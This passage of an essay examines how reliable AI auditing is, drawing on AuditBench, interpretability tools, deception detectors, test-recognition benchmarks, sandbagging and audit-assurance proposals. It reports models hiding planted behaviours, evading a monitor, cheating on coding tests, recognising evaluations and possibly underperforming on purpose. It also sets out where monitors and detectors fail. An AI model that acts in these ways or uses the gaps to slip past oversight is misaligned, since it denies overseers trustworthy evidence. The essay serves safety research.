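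The average success rate was 22.2 percent on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stricter secrecy training. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

Suppose an auditor gives a model a clean result whenever the agent fails to find a hidden behaviour, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then multiplies the odds of a hidden behaviour by 0.42 if the detection rate is 58.0 percent, and by 0.78 if it is 22.2 percent. Auditors don't know which group a new model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools on only one kind of training may create false confidence.

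AuditBench doesn't measure how reliable a clean result would be in practice, because its agent always names ten suspected behaviours, even if it has found nothing. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark also can't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them in isolation, but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three main reasons for it.

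One problem was that the agent didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. The agent also used prefilling badly, often making the model begin its response with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

Tools also distracted the agent. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. With Petri's results, the agent found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it then questioned the model much less itself, and it found another behaviour, excessive concern for animal welfare, in 37 of 64 runs instead of 60.

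The agent also drew the wrong conclusion from evidence that pointed to the fault, as the crew at Macondo had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't discover the cheating.

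A more capable agent might close some of this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of assistance to matter less as agents improve.

### Successes from looking inside

In one AuditBench case, a model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it noticed features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion.

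The tool that translates activations into text, which Anthropic's staff used on Claude Opus 4.6, consists of two language models. One describes the activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on. In an auditing game where agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

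Internal inspection has also explained behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test of 129 questions, each with two answer choices, that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answered without mistakes. Its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

The researchers traced this to *attention*, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of the text. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature for refusing requests, so the model attended less to the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93 percent, recovering about 58 of the 67 lost answers.

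The researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change, which is good evidence that the feature was causing most of the errors. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The work also began with a fault that people had already noticed, so it doesn't show how often such methods find unknown faults.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to explain a model's ordinary behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They judged explanations by whether they helped to predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt.

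In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When they were renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

The researchers collected many such cases, mostly from real users' conversations. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the change moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the rate moved by 15 points or less. Some agents could also query a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or the tool that translates activations into text.

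None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another model spent a night optimising how the agent used each tool. All four researchers had helped to develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

The tools influenced the agent's answers, but they misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The text translations explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the changes that affected behaviour.

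Karvonen and colleagues therefore doubt that success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. A planted behaviour often leaves something out of place in the activations. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an auditor may find that word in the activations even though nothing in the conversation relates to it. The cause of a natural behaviour may be an ordinary part of the prompt, like the name "max", so nothing looks out of place.

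People who use these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the text translations had suggested a hypothesis. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools might still help people choose between guesses, but the main experiment tested something very similar and found no benefit.

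The experiment included only behaviours that people can explain by changing the prompt, without reading activations. The tools might be more useful when changing the prompt can't explain the behaviour, for example when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The agents also couldn't alter activations the way Anthropic's researchers did with the refusal feature, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

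### Why examples of deception are hard to label

Researchers who train a model to flatter users know which fault it has. It is much less clear when a model is being deceptive, and deception is the fault that people most want internal inspection to find. To measure how often a deception detector works, researchers need examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist for the most worrying kind, *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

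One difficulty is telling strategy from reflex. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden to play. Its owner wrongly believes it needs the toilet, but the dog may have no idea of this. Similarly, if researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, the model may simply be responding to the name.

One model that summarised loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may only have picked up a habit that happened to earn rewards.

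Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. Some tests assign the model a role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House. If it then denies that the facility exists, it may be trying to deceive someone or merely playing its part. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, so a statement that contradicts what the model says elsewhere may be an honest answer in that context.

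Such labelling errors could make a detector look far better than it is. Suppose 90 of 100 examples labelled "deceptive" are reflexes or role-play, and ten are strategic deception. A detector that catches 95 percent of the reflexes and role-play but only 10 percent of the strategic deception will flag about 86 of the 100. A buyer who took 86 percent as the detection rate for strategic deception would greatly overestimate it, since the actual rate is 10 percent.

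Researchers can investigate individual cases by changing what the model has reason to believe and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They can also look for intent in the model's written reasoning, a method Smith and colleagues consider sound for the models of 2025 but perhaps not for later ones. A third option is to detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive for making them. Smith and colleagues think these methods help but are probably not enough.

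Real incidents may provide better examples. Lindsey mentions cases in which AI systems tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Researchers would still have to investigate each case before using it as a known example of deception.

### How much sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations from its features, but never perfectly. An auditor who looks only at the features can't see anything that is missing from the reconstruction. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses two common measures of how much is missing.

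The *variance explained* compares the error in the rebuilt activations with their natural variation. If h is the original list of numbers, ĥ the rebuilt list and h̄ the average over many inputs, it is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

*Loss recovered* measures how well the model works when researchers replace its activations with the autoencoder's rebuilt versions. *Loss* is a penalty for giving a low probability to the fragment of text that comes next. For example, the loss might be 2.0 normally, 10.0 when researchers replace the activations with zeros, and 2.4 with the rebuilt activations. The autoencoder would then have recovered 7.6 points of the 8.0-point increase, or 95 percent.

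A rise of 0.4 in the loss means the model typically gives the correct next fragment about a third less probability than before, so the autoencoder captures less than its score suggests. The score is high partly because it uses a model full of zeros as its baseline, and that model performs very badly. Both measures are also averages over ordinary text. If a model behaves dangerously on one passage in 10,000, an autoencoder could leave out everything that drives this behaviour and still get almost the same score.

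*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines the error left when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. A weighted sum of the original activations could predict about half of this error, and an autoencoder with more features might eventually capture some of that half. The other half seemed to contain fewer features still to be learned, so a larger autoencoder may not remove it. More than 90 percent of the variation in the error's size was also predictable. Auditors might therefore be able to tell which passages the autoencoder handles badly, even if they can't tell what it is missing.

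Methods that trace a computation through several layers also leave gaps. In 2025 Anthropic built a version of a model in which up to 30 million features replaced some of the parts. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* reports that this version gave the same output as the original only about half the time. The tracing worked well on about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried. It couldn't reliably show that a concept played no part in a model's computation, which an auditor would need to show to rule out a hidden aim.

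These figures describe tools from 2024 and 2025, and newer tools may do better. None of the figures measures how much of a model's computation people understand, because even a perfect reconstruction of the activations doesn't show how the model uses them.

### Checking the 1,000 most suspicious features

Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examined the 1,000 features that seemed most relevant to malicious behaviour and found none that caused deception. If the autoencoder had a million features, the team would have checked 0.1 percent of them. The inspection's sensitivity could be far higher than 0.1 percent, because the team chose the features that seemed most likely to matter. But it could also be close to zero, because the team relied on the features' labels to choose them, and those labels could be wrong.

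AuditBench shows how a label can mislead. The feature that pointed to cheating on programming problems had a label about input and output formats, so a team looking for signs of malice would probably have left it out of the top 1,000.

The team could also draw the wrong conclusion about features it does examine. Suppose two groups of features can each produce the deception, and only one is in the top 1,000. Switching that group off may change nothing, because the other group takes over. The team would wrongly decide that the first group was harmless.

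Examining a whole network would not guarantee the right explanation either. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on *group operations*, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of how these networks work. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers had studied them closely.

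The safety team could test its method by planting deceptive behaviour in several copies of the model and counting how often the top 1,000 features include one that causes the behaviour. The doubts about planted faults and labels would still apply, but the team would at least learn whether its method can find an easy case.

### Current use of internal inspection

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would concentrate on practical problems and measure its progress on them. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, which now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Part of this work is finding out why models misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer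 systems.

Lindsey also reports that Anthropic now monitors models in use using tools that translate activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution fits the experiments, in which such tools found planted faults but didn't help predict natural behaviour.

An unreliable monitor can be valuable if a model misbehaves repeatedly. A monitor that catches 30 percent of incidents, with independent misses, has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one of ten incidents. It would be much less useful for approving a model before release, because even one serious incident may be unacceptable.

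Monitors that read only a model's words may become less useful. Lindsey notes that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Suppose a model quietly does worse safety research than it could, and a monitor reading its outputs misses this. Researchers could still discover the problem by giving the model matched coding tasks, half described as safety research and half as research to make AI more capable. If it completed, say, 40 percent of the safety tasks and 60 percent of the others over many tasks, they would have found a real fault that nobody planted.

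The researchers could then use the same tasks to test whether reading the model's activations works better. The comparison wouldn't identify the individual runs in which the model had held back, but a monitor that can detect the problem should flag more of the safety runs than of the matched runs, without being given the instructions' description of the work.

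## Where the comparison with neural networks holds and where it fails

Neural networks are easier to inspect than oil wells or pools of mortgages in some ways and harder in others. The table lists the main differences and, for each one, the field most similar to neural networks.

| Difference | Effect on inspection | Closest field |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read every weight and activation | Helps | Software testing |
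| They can repeat a run exactly | Helps | Software testing |
| They can alter a copy to test a suspected cause | Helps | Software testing |
| They can plant faults at will | Helps | Software testing |
| There is no specification for the internals | Hinders | Cancer screening |
| Coverage has no agreed unit | Hinders | Penetration testing |
| Few past models have known outcomes | Hinders | Rating of CDOs |
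| Retraining can make a finding out of date | Hinders | Security certification |
| Every copy has the same missed fault | Mostly hinders | Software testing |
| A model may recognise a test | Hinders | Financial auditing |
| Training against a detector may hide a fault | Hinders | Credit rating |

Software testing is the closest field overall, because a neural network is a program that people can run, copy and change. But auditing is the better comparison if a model may be hiding something, because a company's managers may lie to its auditors, a problem that testers of ordinary programs don't have.

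### Access, repetition and experiments on copies

An airport screener sees only an X-ray image of a bag, and an auditor writes to only a sample of customers, but researchers with full access to a network can record everything it computes on a given input.

The hard part of inspecting a neural network is understanding the recorded activity. In the online discussion of Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a commenter with neuroscience experience wrote that many people in interpretability seem to think neuroscience would be solved if researchers could easily record and alter any neuron. The commenter thinks both fields face the same basic problems and that easier experiments don't remove them.

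If researchers fix the random choices, they can rerun an input and get essentially the same activations, so other teams can check a finding. Nobody can rerun the test at Macondo. But an exact repeat provides no new evidence about whether a fault exists, because a clean run will be clean again either way. To get new evidence, the auditor needs a different input or a different tool.

The biggest advantage is probably that researchers can experiment on copies. Doctors can't remove a suspicious lump from a copy of a patient to see whether the symptoms stop, but Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they suppressed a refusal feature and the model's accuracy recovered. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the reverse experiment, in which the company strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model began to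 mention the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

Faults are also easier to plant in neural networks than in what most other fields inspect. Researchers would not plant tumours in patients to test screening, but they could run AuditBench's agent thousands of times on models with planted faults. Planted faults may, however, be easier to find than natural ones.

### No specification and no agreed unit

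A software tester can compare a program's output with what its documentation requires, and an auditor can compare accounts with the accounting rules. Testers can also compare AI models' outputs with the rules that AI companies publish for how their models should behave, but nothing similar exists for the models' internals. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

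Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a neural network, so an inspector who finds an unfamiliar one can't easily tell whether it is a fault. Nobody designed the human body either, but pathologists have examined huge numbers of healthy and cancerous samples and know what each looks like. Researchers have no comparable collection of known examples of deception in language models.

Software testers can agree on how many statements a program has, but it is unclear what share of a neural network an inspection has covered. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. That would put coverage at roughly 3 percent or less, but the billion is a guess. The number found also depends on the tool. An autoencoder with a larger dictionary might replace one feature for birds with separate features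 for 50 kinds of bird, which would change the percentage without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of the network.

Like people who inspect neural networks, penetration testers can't calculate what percentage of the possible problems they have checked, because nobody can count all the ways into a company's systems. They report which systems they tried to enter and for how long, which is more useful than a made-up percentage.

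### Few known outcomes, frequent changes and many copies

Cancer researchers can check clean results against records of who later developed cancer. No such record exists of which released models had a hidden aim, so nobody can count how many of the models' clean results were wrong. Even if 50 past models were known to be free of hidden aims, the rule of three would only exclude rates of hidden aims above 6 percent, and the next model might differ from all of them. Rating agencies were in a similar position with CDOs, which were too new to have a record in a national housing slump.

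More common kinds of misbehaviour provide better data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests. Its staff estimated how often the monitor missed cheating that they had found by hand, and reported their counts as lower bounds. This is good practice, although cheating that people had already recognised may be easier than average for a monitor to catch.

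A clean result applies to one set of weights, and companies often retrain their models. A model's behaviour can also change when its weights don't, such as when the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose certificates that name the version and settings they cover and lapse after any important change, but there is no agreement yet on which changes are important. Inspectors have an advantage over doctors here because they can compare two files to see whether any weight has changed.

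When a model is copied, any fault that inspection missed is copied too. Someone who buys 1,000 valves, each with a 1.2 percent chance of a crack, should expect about 12 cracked ones. A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model with a 1.2 percent chance of a hidden fault will most likely have no faulty copies, but there is a 1.2 percent chance that all 1,000 are faulty. The expected number of faulty units is the same, but the worst case is much worse. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) gives an example from ordinary software, in which one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

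Copies also make it easier to learn from a miss, though this helps only if the first incident isn't a disaster. Misbehaviour by one copy of a model is evidence about every copy, and one correction can fix them all, whereas an undetected tumour in one patient is almost no evidence about whether the next patient has one.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model might behave better in a test if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas an upcoming scan has no effect on a tumour.

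In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

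Some of this may reflect writing style. All the models tended to rate real sessions with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini, and Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for this.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes could also tell test prompts from ordinary ones by their activations in all six models studied.

But a model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and a model that notices may not change its behaviour. Suppose 60 percent of faulty models recognise a test, and the test catches 90 percent of those that don't. If all the models that recognise the test behave well during it, the test catches only 36 percent of all faulty models. If only a tenth of them do, it still catches about 85 percent. EvalDetectBench doesn't measure how often models that recognise a test change their behaviour.

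The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several studies. In one from 2026, reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) warns that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

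One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. This was sensible, since the model could have behaved well either because it was aligned or because it recognised the test. The crew at Macondo faced a similar ambiguity but declared their test a success.

Internal methods may help here. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. Auditors have no comparable way to make a dishonest manager act as if unobserved. However, the researchers had trained this behaviour into the model, so the method may work less well on a model that learned to recognise tests by itself.

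### Training against a detector

If a company trains a model until a deception detector stops flagging it, the model will pass whether the training removed the deception or only the pattern the detector detects. A clean result from that detector then has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence that the deception is gone, however sensitive the detector was before. Banks made credit ratings less informative in a similar way when they adjusted mortgage pools until the pools just passed a rating agency's model.

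Training can remove a sign of a fault without removing the fault. The loan-summarising model of 2025 learned to express a bias in a way its monitor didn't catch, and AuditBench's models of 2026 became more secretive when training penalised confessions.

Researchers set up both experiments, so the results can't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Neither model was trained against a detector that reads activations, so it is unclear how well such a detector would work on a model trained against it.

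A company can protect itself by keeping one detector out of training and using it only for the final check, but repeated use would weaken that check too. Suppose every version of a model has the fault, and the detector has an independent 90 percent chance of catching it in each version. A company that keeps making new versions will then need ten attempts on average to get a pass. The company should report how many versions failed before one passed.

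Developers can also train models to cooperate with inspection, for example by being honest or reasoning more clearly. Experts interviewed for the UK AISI report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether this cooperation would carry over from training to real use.

### How reliable can internal inspection become?

Amodei argues for inspecting models internally because outside tests are weak. He says that judging whether a model is deceptive from what it says is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but nobody should rely on them. He wants a check-up that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, which he calls an "MRI for AI". In April 2025 he bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive first. Anthropic's goal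 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

That deadline has not passed, but Anthropic's interpretability team was still cautious about its monitoring tools in December 2026.

Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who was writing in a personal capacity, had once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. By May 2025 he no longer expected any current research, whether on a model's internals or its behaviour, to provide them for superintelligent systems. He thought people held behavioural tests to a strict standard but overlooked equally serious problems with internal methods, such as overlapping features and errors in the tools. He still favours interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and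 work.

Nanda's and Anthropic's positions are closer than they look because they apply different standards. Nanda roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool that finds 90 percent of problems would meet Anthropic's goal, but it would miss 10 percent of them, 100 times the share that Nanda's standard allows.

Three layers that each miss 10 percent of faults would together meet that standard if their misses were independent. If the layers share blind spots, they would catch fewer faults together, as a panel of similar auditors does. Nobody has measured how much the misses overlap for the combinations of tools that companies use.

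One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could get around the problem of ruling out hidden deception by running only the part they understood. Another participant replied that the current standard for understanding isn't strict enough for this, because a reconstruction of a model's activations may carry over details that nobody has interpreted, and features may not mean quite what their labels suggest.

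Another commenter thought researchers might need to know only whether deception was rising or falling from one model to the next. This is a more modest aim, because a tool that misses 70 percent of cases can still show a trend if it misses the same share in every model. But if a newer model is better at hiding deception, the count will fall even if the amount of deception stays the same.

### Explicit arguments for safety

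In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that much of the work on safety cases for AI treats a model as safe to release because its developers tested it and found no problem. Aircraft engineers run tests too, but their safety argument also covers the decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to begin before training, for instance with choices that limit what a model can learn about weapons, and to continue until the company withdraws the model.

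This would add evidence that a final test leaves out. But nobody can calculate a model's aims from its training plan the way an engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its design. Careful decisions during training are therefore weaker evidence than careful decisions in engine design, and the argument still depends heavily on tests.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, though they accept that a badly done one becomes "paper safety", as the Nimrod's did.

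Even a good argument is of little use if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents make this lack of understanding more likely. They propose that decision-makers state what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it and challenge it. They have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

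### Four assurance levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine AI companies at one of four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels give auditors more access and require them to take less on trust.

| Level | Access and time | Problems auditors could find | Problems they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Mainly queries to one system, over a few weeks or months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
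| 2, moderate | Some internal access, documents and interviews, over months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample |
| 3, high | Full access to models and records, over several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

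They recommend level 1 audits for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, at least $1 million for level 2, and several million a year for the two higher levels, which were not yet feasible in January 2026.

The proposal also deals with false assurance about a whole company. An audit could correctly find that a company's best-known product is safe even though an internal model with more permissions is unsafe. Two components that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how the company makes decisions and uses its computers, and to list what they excluded and why.

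Like "reasonable" and "limited" assurance in accounting, the levels describe how much auditors can see and how thoroughly they look, but don't include a measured rate of how often auditors miss problems.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander concentrate on whether the auditor is independent of the AI system under audit. Their protocol of September 2026 gives a grade from 0 to 3 for each of three things:

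- *Control* depends on who appoints and pays the auditor. A separate firm paid by the audited company gets a 2, and only a third party such as a regulator can earn a 3 for its auditor.
- *Shared technology* matters if the auditor uses AI. An auditing system built on the same model as the audited one gets a 0.
- *Evidence* depends on who could have altered the records without detection. An AI system's own account of what it did gets a 0.

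The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 overall if it uses the audited company's model to read that model's own reports.

They illustrate this with a company whose internal auditors use an AI from the same family as the AI they are checking. Suppose each AI misses 10 percent of faults, and 90 percent of those misses have a shared cause. When the first AI has missed a fault, the second will catch it only about 9.9 percent of the time. If the internal team then reports 60 percent of what it finds, the audit brings to light

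0.099 × 0.6 = 5.9%

of the faults that the first AI missed. An outside firm that used the same AI but reported 90 percent of its findings would reach only 8.9 percent. These inputs are assumptions, so the results illustrate the argument and don't measure any real audit.

The protocol also requires auditors to state what each record covers, because an authentic record may be incomplete. In one example, a company that checks web pages had to exclude 82 addresses from its results because its software stopped at a fixed size limit and may have read only the beginning of those pages. The records were genuine, but they couldn't support a conclusion about the whole page.

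A high grade doesn't guarantee that an audit is useful. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a completely independent auditor with tamper-proof evidence may still ask the wrong questions.

### The outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

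Six outside reviewers, including Barrett, spent about four person-months on this argument and published their findings in April 2026. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for making its claims unusually clear. But they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or meant it only as research. The case also didn't define "severe harm" or explain which teams would use the model and who would oversee them.

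The reviewers objected most strongly to the claim about stealth. Neither the CrowdStrike outage nor a 2012 error at the trading firm Knight Capital involved stealth. The Knight Capital error sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. These accidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and cause severe harm, so a model with the right access might not need exceptional stealth, though they don't show that a scheming model would succeed.

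The reviewers also judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported DeepMind's conclusion that it lacked such stealth in real use. One reason is that DeepMind hadn't ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Another is that the model might have tools or information in real use that it didn't have in the tests.

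The review has limitations. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which guards against confirmation bias but may also have made them too critical. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the documents they reported missing may exist. They also judged the case by the standards for a release decision, which may be unfair if the case was only research.

The review appeared after Google had released newer models. Four person-months is a small effort for a safety-critical system, but a review that comes after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

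### Would these proposals have prevented the earlier failures?

A check of who controls the evidence would have helped most at Wirecard. By analogy with Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, EY would get a 2 for control, because it was a separate firm paid by its client, but probably a 0 for relying on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, which would make its overall grade 0. The assurance levels would have helped less. Auditors at level 1 trust much of what a company tells them, and at level 2 they still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them, so an AI company that behaved like Wirecard could pass either level.

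The proposals only partly address the conflict of interest that arises when issuers pay for their own ratings. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay from level 3 upwards, and they want standard contracts to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. But the levels available now still allow the company to pay. Private credit ratings also show that changing who pays isn't enough if the new payer benefits from a good result.

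Before 2008 the rating agencies were separate companies, but their models had the same basic design. A grade for shared technology might have exposed that common design if it had covered financial models. It would not have revealed that every agency had underestimated the risk of a national fall in house prices, because people can make the same mistake without sharing any technology.

An outside review like DeepMind's might have helped with the Nimrod, since the aircraft's safety case rested on assumptions that a critical reader could have questioned. The reviewers would have needed access to the aircraft to find the exposed pipe, and the authority to ground it.

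Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It could discipline careless auditors, but if it reported fewer deficiencies over time, the decline would be as hard to interpret as the PCAOB's decline from 20 to 8 percent.

None of the three approaches requires auditors to show how many faults they miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to report their detection and false alarm rates, but only if somebody has measured those rates. The accreditation scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose could provide these measurements. The accrediting body could give each auditor a mixture of models with and without planted faults, keep the answers secret, and publish how many faults the auditor found and how many sound models it flagged as faulty.
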